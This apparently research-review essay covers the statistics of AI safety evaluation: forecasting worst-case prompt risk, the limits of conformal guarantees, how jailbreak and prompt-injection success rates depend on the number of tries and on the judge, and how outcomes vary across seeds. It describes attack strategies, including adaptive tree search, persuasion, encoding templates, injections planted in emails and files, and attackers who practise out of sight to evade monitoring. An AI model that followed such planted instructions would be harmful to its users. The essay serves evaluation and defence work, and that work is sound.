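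Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests for the same substance, then split the requests into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each evaluation set, which amounts to extrapolating from ordinary prompts rather than from the worst ones.

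| Forecast of worst-query risk | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. In many of these misses, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low. These matter most for safety, because they could lead a developer to release a model whose worst prompt is more dangerous than expected.

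In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

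The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it, but they didn't test either kind of change.

A forecast can be wrong even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to an unusual and dangerous type. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, whereas a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the test misses them, the line through the ten highest scores describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was starting the answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.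 In one case, chosen for its large error, they split the prompts at random into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the error to several causes. Chance variation in the few highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, a missing type of prompt makes it too low, and a tail that curves instead of following a straight line can do either. Because the shape of the tail depends on the model, they propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk.

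### Measuring rare answers

Sampling is too slow for measuring small elicitation probabilities directly. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 500 answers will usually see none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They make the copy by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common, and then correct for the change:

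estimate = average of h(y) · p_model(y) / p_unsafe(y), over answers y from the unsafe copy

Here h(y) is 1 if a judge model rates the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the ratio compares how likely each version is to give that answer. If the unsafe copy gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe copy will be harmful, so the estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 0.01%, which is correct. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling across several models with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

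The method removes a weakness in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues because it counts any answer that the judge labels harmful, not just one fixed sentence. It also makes comparing many wordings practical. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test set with one wording of each request can therefore miss a worst case that differs by only a few words.

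They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

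*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) holds the sampling fixed and looks for rare prompts instead. Its method needs only the model's answers and reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten passes a first severity threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through four thresholds, then one prompt in 10,000 passes them all. Each stage generates new prompts near those that passed the previous one, so the tester never has to wait for a one-in-10,000 event. In tests on very long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, as few as 200 evaluations were enough.

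The resulting probability applies only to the prompts the method generates. It builds these by turning random numbers into tokens using a second language model, and using a different second model changed the results substantially. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the figures as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for every input

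These forecasts all rely on assumptions about untested prompts. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to any model's predictions, needs much weaker assumptions, but its guarantee holds only on average. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a doctor who wants to tell each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure.

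In the simplest version, the doctor fits a prediction model on half of the past patients and measures its errors on the other half. Suppose the second half has 99 patients. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. The doctor extends each prediction by that amount in both directions, and the resulting interval contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This works even if the model predicts badly, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones.

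The 95% is an average over patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If 5% of patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for every one of them and right for everybody else. A safety filter for a chatbot could have the same fault: it could classify 95% of requests correctly and still fail on every request in a language that makes up 5% of traffic. Conditional coverage is the stronger promise that the interval is right 95% of the time for each kind of patient, however specific:

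marginal: P( Y is in the interval ) ≥ 95%

conditional: P( Y is in the interval, given X = x ) ≥ 95%, for almost every x

X is what the doctor knows about the patient and Y is the outcome.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can keep the conditional promise. Suppose X includes precise measurements, so no two patients match exactly. Imagine two populations that differ only in patients whose measurements are extremely close to those of one particular person. In the first, these patients respond normally to the drug, and in the second they respond wildly. If the group is small enough, the doctor's data will almost certainly include nobody from it. The data then look the same in both populations, so the doctor gives the same interval, which has to be wide enough for both responses. Since the wild response could be any number, the interval's expected length has to be infinite. Barber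 and colleagues credit the full proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

Text is made of discrete symbols, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts, but its reasoning does. A test gives no information about wordings it doesn't include unless we assume that similar wordings get similar treatment, and the xenophobia example shows how badly that assumption can fail. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control (2025)* lists related impossibility results for the average outcome at a given input, which is the elicitation probability when harm is scored pass or fail.

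A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups and promise 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A doctor can achieve this by using 99.5% intervals for everyone. At most 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong interval, and even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, that group's error rate is 5%. But the intervals may be too wide to be useful, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the promise has to hold for every possible group of that size.

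A promise is still possible for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, with a separate margin of error for each. By the ranking argument, each group then needs at least 19 held-out cases of its own for 95% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%. Barber and colleagues also showed that useful promises are possible for some larger collections of overlapping groups, such as all sets of patients who resemble one another, if the collection is simple enough relative to the amount of data. For a chatbot, the groups could be topics or languages. The promise would still cover only the average within each group, so a filter could meet a 99.9% target for medical questions and fail every time on one rare way of asking about a dose.

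## Attacks: what a jailbreak success rate counts

Random testing will seldom find the one wording that always makes a model fail, but an attacker will search for it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents, in which the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the agent reads as it works, hoping the agent will follow it. Developers usually summarize tests of both attacks with an attack success rate (ASR).

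A jailbreak success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieves, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. A goal might be to get a guide to building a phishing website, and it typically counts as achieved if any of the permitted tries works. Suppose a tester makes ten tries at each of ten goals, and ten of the 100 tries succeed. The attempt-level rate is 10%. The goal-level rate is also 10% if all ten successes came on the same goal, but it is 100% if each goal had one.

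Tests of agents usually call the goals "scenarios". If the attacker gets k tries at each one, and r is the attempt-level rate, then

r ≤ scenario-level rate ≤ k · r

because every broken scenario accounts for at least one success and at most k. With 200 tries per scenario, an attempt-level rate of 0.5% is compatible with any scenario-level rate from 0.5% to 100%.

### One try against 392

Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a leading rival. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the rival method refined a string of characters over 500 steps to add to each request, then sampled one answer. The new method left each request unchanged and sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings of the model's word-choice controls. A scoring program picked the most promising of those 392 answers, and a judge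 model decided whether it was harmful.

So the 89% is the rate of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 31% is the success rate for a single try. A request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 independent tries. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the rival method as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

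Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried the plain request only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the plain requests had a success rate of 31%, and the best jailbreak had 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, the success rate was 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

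Even some of the 31% may not reflect harm. The requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately varied the number of tries. They tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests. One attack wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other has the model keep rewriting the request until it stops refusing.

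| | Story attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 32% (one answer) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised set-up | 66% (five answers) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points in the original set-up but trailed by 50 in the revised one, which capped each attack at five answers per request. The revision also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers. Even when both attacks produce the same number of answers, the rewriting attack makes extra calls to the model to revise its prompts and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues ran each set-up only once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, though chance is unlikely to explain an 82-point swing on 50 requests.

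### Who decides that an attack worked

The choice of judge can change the result even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three automated judges. The simplest judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) and ranked first. A language model judge that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted only four of the 150 as successes (2.7%), which ranked the same attack last.

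Much of the gap came from answers that neither refused nor helped. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, accepted 63% of the translation cases but none of the story attack cases, of which the language-model judge accepted 37%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. If α is the true success rate for single answers, then on average

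measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to err towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other.

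Repeated tries make false alarms a much bigger problem. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never says anything harmful will appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 tries at each. This may have happened when Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% according to the phrase-matching judge, 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to the language-model judge and 42% according to an informal reading by hand. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, if the reading by hand is about right, repetition alone produced harmful answers to about 40% of the requests, even though the model had refused all of them on a single try, according to all three judges.

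### Rare successes and broken scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. In its coding test, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan planted instructions in material that a coding agent reads. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

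Both figures are needed to see that the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. A reader who saw only one might think the agent was nearly safe (0.56%) or that it was easily broken (32.5%). There were 8,000 tries, so 0.56% is about 45 successes. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the tries independent, the attacker would have broken about 27 of them, according to the repetition formula. The attacker actually broke 13, with an average of three or four successes in each.

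In the computer-use test, where the agent works through a screen as a person would, the successes were far more concentrated. About 15 of 2,800 tries succeeded, or 0.54%, almost the same rate per try as in the coding test. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about nine. It broke one, where about 7.5% of tries worked. The same average can describe an agent with a dozen or so slightly weak points or an agent with one very weak point, and the developer of the second can presumably fix most of the problem by studying one scenario.

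Anthropic also ran the tests with probes, which inspect what the agent reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the probes lowered the attempt-level rate in the coding test from 0.45% to 0.41% (from about 36 successes to 33), but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. We can't tell from these data whether the probes helped. If each attempt on a scenario has a 0.5% chance of success, all 200 attempts will fail 37% of the time, so the list of broken scenarios changes from run to run by luck. A probe that only blocks attacks also has no obvious way to make a safe scenario vulnerable, which also suggests that the rise was due to chance. But a developer who reported only one of the two rates would have announced an improvement or a setback, depending on which rate it chose.

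Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the same coding test, with 40 scenarios and 200 tries in each. The figures here are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
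| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes clearly work here, but how well depends on whether we count attempts or scenarios. For Fable 5.1, they cut successful attempts by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter reduces the chance of success per try from 5% to 1.1%, it removes 78% of the successes, but an attacker with 200 tries still has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

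The table's figures for Opus 5 also differ greatly from those in July, when the attacker succeeded on 0.56% of tries and broke 13 scenarios. One likely reason is that Anthropic's September tests were the first to include the requests that Claude products pass to an older model when a filter detects a risk of cyberattack or biological harm. In July, the attacker succeeded on 7.03% of tries against that older model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had handled about a third of the September tries and failed at the same rate, it would account for the whole increase. A safeguard against one kind of misuse may therefore have exposed users to another, and a test of Opus 5 alone would have missed this.

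### What one try predicts about fifteen

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of fixed attacks, collected from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. For each model, it reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 tries. These rates offer another check on concentration, because the repetition formula gives the 10-try and 15-try rates to expect from the one-try rate if scenarios are equally vulnerable and tries are independent. For some older models, The Decoder and VentureBeat reported results from longer series of tries.

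| Model and source | One try | Number of tries | Prediction | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July card | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July card | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5, September card | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, September card | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
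| Opus 4.6 on computer use, VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Every published rate is below its prediction, as Jensen's inequality requires when some scenarios are easier to break than others. The gap is wide for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figures are about what one would see if attacks succeeded on one try in seven in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Other patterns would also fit, but not one in which every scenario is equally easy to break.

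For the safest models, this check is weaker than it looks. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is rounded. Anthropic also gives the counts, five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. With that rate, the formula's prediction for 15 tries drops from 1.5% to 1.05%, almost exactly the published rate, so the apparent concentration came from rounding. When successes are this rare, the chance of at least one in 15 tries is close to 15 times the chance in one, whether or not the failures cluster, so short series reveal little about clustering. The coding test could reveal it because the attacker had 200 tries.

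Comparisons between models also change with the number of tries. In the July figures, a single attack was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, but the ratio fell to ten when the attacker had 15 tries, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. (The Claude models ran without their extra safeguards, while the others ran in their public versions, with whatever protections those include.) The rates also depend on the version of the benchmark. Opus 5's 15-try rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when Gray Swan expanded it from 28 scenarios to 37 and added 670 attacks.

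Fable 5.1 has the best results of any Claude model on this benchmark, and only 0.3% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries in the benchmark's coding scenarios. In a separate coding test in the same document, an attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios. That attacker had more tries, but this explains only part of the difference, because even a single try worked 9.26% of the time. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models, whereas Gray Swan trained the coding test's attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

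### Best-of-N attacks

A "best-of-N" attack makes N tries and keeps the best result. The simplest version sends the same request each time. Another version makes a small random change to the request before each try, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a tougher baseline for new jailbreaks.

Each try then uses a new wording, so a request that never produces harm in its original wording may still do so in another. The relevant probability is now the average over all the variations the attacker might generate, rather than the probability for one particular prompt.

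More tries keep producing successes, but with diminishing returns. Against Opus 4.5, 66% of attackers would still be unsuccessful after ten tries and 37% after 100. If one in 20 tries had worked in every scenario, almost none would still be unsuccessful after 100. Under the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived, the unsuccessful share is multiplied by a constant factor each time the number of tries grows tenfold. That factor was about 0.56 between ten and 100 tries, so if the decline follows the power law, 21% would still be unsuccessful after 1,000 tries and 12% after 10,000.

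Those forecasts rest on two data points, so they only illustrate the pattern. The factor was about 0.70 between one try and ten, so the decline was still getting steeper, and the true figures after 1,000 tries could be lower than forecast.

### Averages that hide the strongest attacks

A success rate can also average over kinds of attack, so it depends on how many weak ones the tester included. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals. In two of the four attack families, another AI model rewrites the request in response to the target's refusals. A third family uses a single persuasive reframing, and the fourth applies six fixed templates, such as one that encodes the request. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the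 answer harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Rate | Fable 5 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (adaptive) | 667 of 7,826 | 8.52% | 393 of 7,826 | 5.02% |
| Repeated rewriting (adaptive) | 333 of 4,346 | 7.66% | 177 of 3,766 | 4.70% |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 | 3.00% | 33 of 7,826 | 0.42% |
| Fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 | 0.17% | 17 of 46,956 | 0.04% |
| All attempts pooled | 1,315 of 66,954 | 1.96% | 620 of 66,374 | 0.93% |

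Franco reports the attack families separately, and the last row shows why. Fixed templates make up 70% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 but only 6% of the successes, so they lower the pooled rate to less than a quarter of the rate for tree search. Adding six more templates with the same results would lower the pooled rate to 1.2% without making the model any safer. Weighting the families equally gives a rate of 4.8%. None of these averages describes a real attacker, who would hardly spend 70% of the time on methods that almost never work.

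Since an attacker can choose the method, a better summary is the share of goals that at least one attack family achieves. For Opus 4.8, it must be at least 8.5%, because tree search alone achieved that share. It can't exceed 16.8%, which would require each of the 1,315 successes to be on a different goal. Even the lower limit is more than four times the pooled rate.

"Attempt" also means different things in different rows. An attempt with a fixed template is one prompt, while an attempt with repeated rewriting could involve eight parallel searches of up to 12 rounds each, or up to 96 prompts. So the adaptive attacks had more tries as well as better methods, but the number of tries probably isn't the main reason they succeeded. Against the two Fable models, more than half of tree search's successes came at the first of three steps.

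Averaging over topics hides as much as averaging over attacks. Franco later tested Fable 5.1 with only tree search and persuasion attacks. The combined success rate was 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5 on the same two attack families. On requests about psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1's rate was 45.6%. Opus 4.8's highest rate was 26.7%, on phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models were close to zero. Anyone choosing between these models would need to know which harms matter most to them.

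The ranking of the three models is less certain than it looks from the figures. Fable 5.1 was tested with a newer attacker model than the other two, which may have made it look worse. The order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges must confirm a success. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two are enough, and better if three or more must agree. Fable 5 ranks first at every threshold.

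Part of Fable 5's lead comes from often returning no text. It replied to only 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to answer. For someone worried about harmful output, a blank response is as good as a refusal, so the success rate across all attempts is more relevant. The rate among attempts that got a reply would matter more to a developer who planned to make the model answer more often.

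### Attackers who can't try forever

Anthropic argues in both cards that its tests with 200 tries assume an unusually strong attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly which system the target uses, and every extra try increases the chance of detection.

A simple calculation shows how much detection could help. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try gets the attacker caught and shut out. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens,

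chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

If p is 0.56%, the average in the July coding test, and the developer catches 5% of failed tries, the attacker's chance of success is about 10%, compared with 67% for 200 tries without detection. But in the one weak scenario of the computer-use test, where p was 7.5%, the chance is still 62%. Monitoring helps most in scenarios that would take many tries to break. It helps much less in weak scenarios, where the attacker may well succeed before anyone notices.

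The argument is weaker when attackers can practise out of sight. Someone who plans to hide an instruction on a web page can first test it on their own agent, through an ordinary subscription, and publish only a version that works. The only attempt on the victim's system is then one that succeeds. Developers can watch for this kind of testing on their own services, but not on an open model that the attacker runs themselves. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another.

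The coding test was also easier for the model, in one respect, than a real attack might be. Gray Swan trained its attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might have broken more than 31 scenarios.

Zero successes can also mislead when the number of tries is small. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers had ten tries at each of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 and broke none. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations that agents meet, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that ten such tries would break fewer than 2.3% of those situations. Ten tries is realistic for a cautious attacker, but the test didn't measure how often a patient attacker would succeed with more.

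Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate as a curve over the number of tries, instead of at a single point. Readers could then look up the rate for the number of tries they expect an attacker to get, such as five if they expect monitoring to stop the attacker by then, or more if they doubt the monitoring.

### Master keys and lock-picking

A developer can aim to rule out universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, or set the harder target of preventing an attacker from finding a separate jailbreak for each request.

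Each of the six fixed templates in Franco's study makes the same change to every request, so each is a candidate for a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. Together they had 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so even the best of them worked on at most 1.0% of the 7,826 goals. The model looks very secure against these six templates, but tree search, which tailors the attack to each request, achieved 8.5%, and an attacker willing to work on each request separately would do at least that well. Six templates are also a tiny sample of all possible ones, so their failure is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

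Which target matters more depends on how many answers the harm requires. Suppose an attacker needs help with 50 separate steps of a dangerous project. A tailored jailbreak takes 100 tries per step, a universal one takes 1,000 tries to find and then always works, and the developer catches one failed try in 1,000. The tailored approach involves 4,950 failures, so the attacker has less than a 1% chance of finishing undetected. The search for a universal jailbreak involves 999 failures, which leaves a 37% chance. An attacker who needs only one answer does better with a tailored jailbreak, since 99 failures leave a 91% chance of escaping notice. Ruling out universal jailbreaks is therefore a sensible goal for harms that require extended technical help, but it offers little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

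Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can use it on their first try, with no failed attempts for a monitor to catch. Prompt injections can also be reused. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that hijacks every agent asked to summarize it. The attacker has to find a working injection only once, and the number of victims depends on how many people use the same agent.

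## Random seeds: repeated runs and repeated training

Repeated runs can cause harm even without an attacker. If two customers use the same words to ask an agent to cancel a hotel booking, the agent may cancel the booking for one and make a second booking for the other, only because the sampling seeds differed.

A released model comes from one training run, so a claim about that model should hold the training run fixed and summarize harm over sampling seeds. A claim about a training method, such as "this recipe teaches models to refuse harmful requests", covers every model the recipe might produce, so it should report how much harm varies across training runs.

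Using either claim in place of the other is misleading. Suppose a recipe produces a model with a 1% harm rate nine times in ten and a model with a 20% harm rate the tenth time. A researcher who trains once will probably measure 1% and recommend the recipe, but one in ten developers who follow the recommendation will get a model with a 20% harm rate. The average over training runs, 2.9%, also greatly understates the harm rate of that model.

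More testing of one model doesn't solve the researcher's problem. With r training runs and s independent tests of each,

variance of the overall average = (training variance) / r + (sampling variance) / (r · s)

A larger s shrinks only the second term.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For sampling seeds, researchers who test agents often report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a task counts towards pass@k if its highest score in k runs reaches the pass mark, and towards pass^k if its lowest score does.

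The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on what happens to the failed runs. Pass@k is enough for a programmer who can run ten attempts and keep one that works, or for an attacker who resamples until the model complies. A bank whose agent moves money on every run needs pass^k. If "success" means that the agent did no harm, pass^k is one minus the chance of at least one harmful run in k.

Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time even though one has an 80% chance on every task and the other always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth.

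| | 80% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| Pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

For the first agent, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. At a fixed average success rate, differences between tasks raise pass^k and lower pass@k, because p^k is convex in p while the repetition formula is concave. An average success rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 between about 17% and 80%.

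Testers can estimate both numbers from m runs of a task, of which c succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the formulas, which testers then average over tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs, which makes the estimate of pass^8 1/45, or 2.2%. This differs from the 17% above because the estimate is very noisy. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the estimate is zero in about 32% of ten-run tests, 2.2% in 30% of them, 20% in 27% and 100% in 11%. The average across tests is 17%, so the formula is fine for a test with hundreds of tasks but nearly useless for one task.

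Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9% on average, and its chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, though its results on many tasks still varied between runs. The gap between the best and worst of ten complete test runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. If a new agent beats an old one by three points on one run each, the difference may be due to chance.

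The gap can be wider for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. For the roughly 42% of tasks that it completed in some runs but not others, a single demonstration is little guide to whether the agent will succeed for the next user.

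### Turning the randomness off

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs. The model then always picks the most likely next word, so the sampling seed should have no effect. But tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word, and one changed word can lead an agent to take different actions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between runs was no smaller at temperature zero.

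Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues went further and also removed the rounding differences that come from processing several requests together. Pass^3 rose for two agents but fell for a third, from 22% to 17%. Clearer instructions helped more. When they rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the apparent randomness had come from vague requests, which the agent read in different reasonable ways on different runs. (The rewriting drew on the grading program, so a real user's clarification might help less.)

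A model that always gives the same output for the same prompt can still be unsafe. If a model's occasional failures are spread evenly across prompts, removing the randomness could make it fail every time on certain prompts instead.

Whether a model refuses a request can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the answers fell into more than one of three categories: refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature 1 alone, the range was 13% to 24%. At temperature 0 it was still 5% to 12%, though some of that came from the judge model classifying answers inconsistently.

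For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common category among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Larsen treats that majority category as the truth, which makes sense for describing typical behaviour but not for finding harm, because a request that gets 19 refusals and one set of working instructions counts as refused. Answers were highly unstable for 89% of copyright requests but for none of the 15 self-harm requests, so the overall figure probably overstates the instability on the most dangerous topics.

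### The worst of k answers

Pass^k requires a pass mark, and changing the mark can change how the models rank. *Claw-Eval* found that its pass^3 ranking stayed much the same for marks near 0.75 but changed more at 0.9. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and a grader model scores each answer against criteria written by physicians. The benchmark avoids the need for a pass mark by using worst-at-k, which takes the lowest score among k answers to each conversation and then averages these scores over conversations.

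Suppose a model answers one question ten times, scoring 0.9 on nine answers and 0.1 on the other. Its mean is 0.82. Five answers drawn at random from the ten include the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.5, and worst-at-10 is 0.1. The measure takes the worst case over sampling seeds but then averages over conversations, so a model that always mishandles one rare emergency loses at most 1/5,000 of its score.

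The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same measure to 60 cases of its own, with ten answers to each. By k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialist medical model, had fallen by about a third, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two-thirds. Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1. Those models are old, and more recent HealthBench results don't always include a worst case. For example, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the mean of three runs, which would almost entirely hide the single bad answer in the example above.

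### Measuring consistency separately from success

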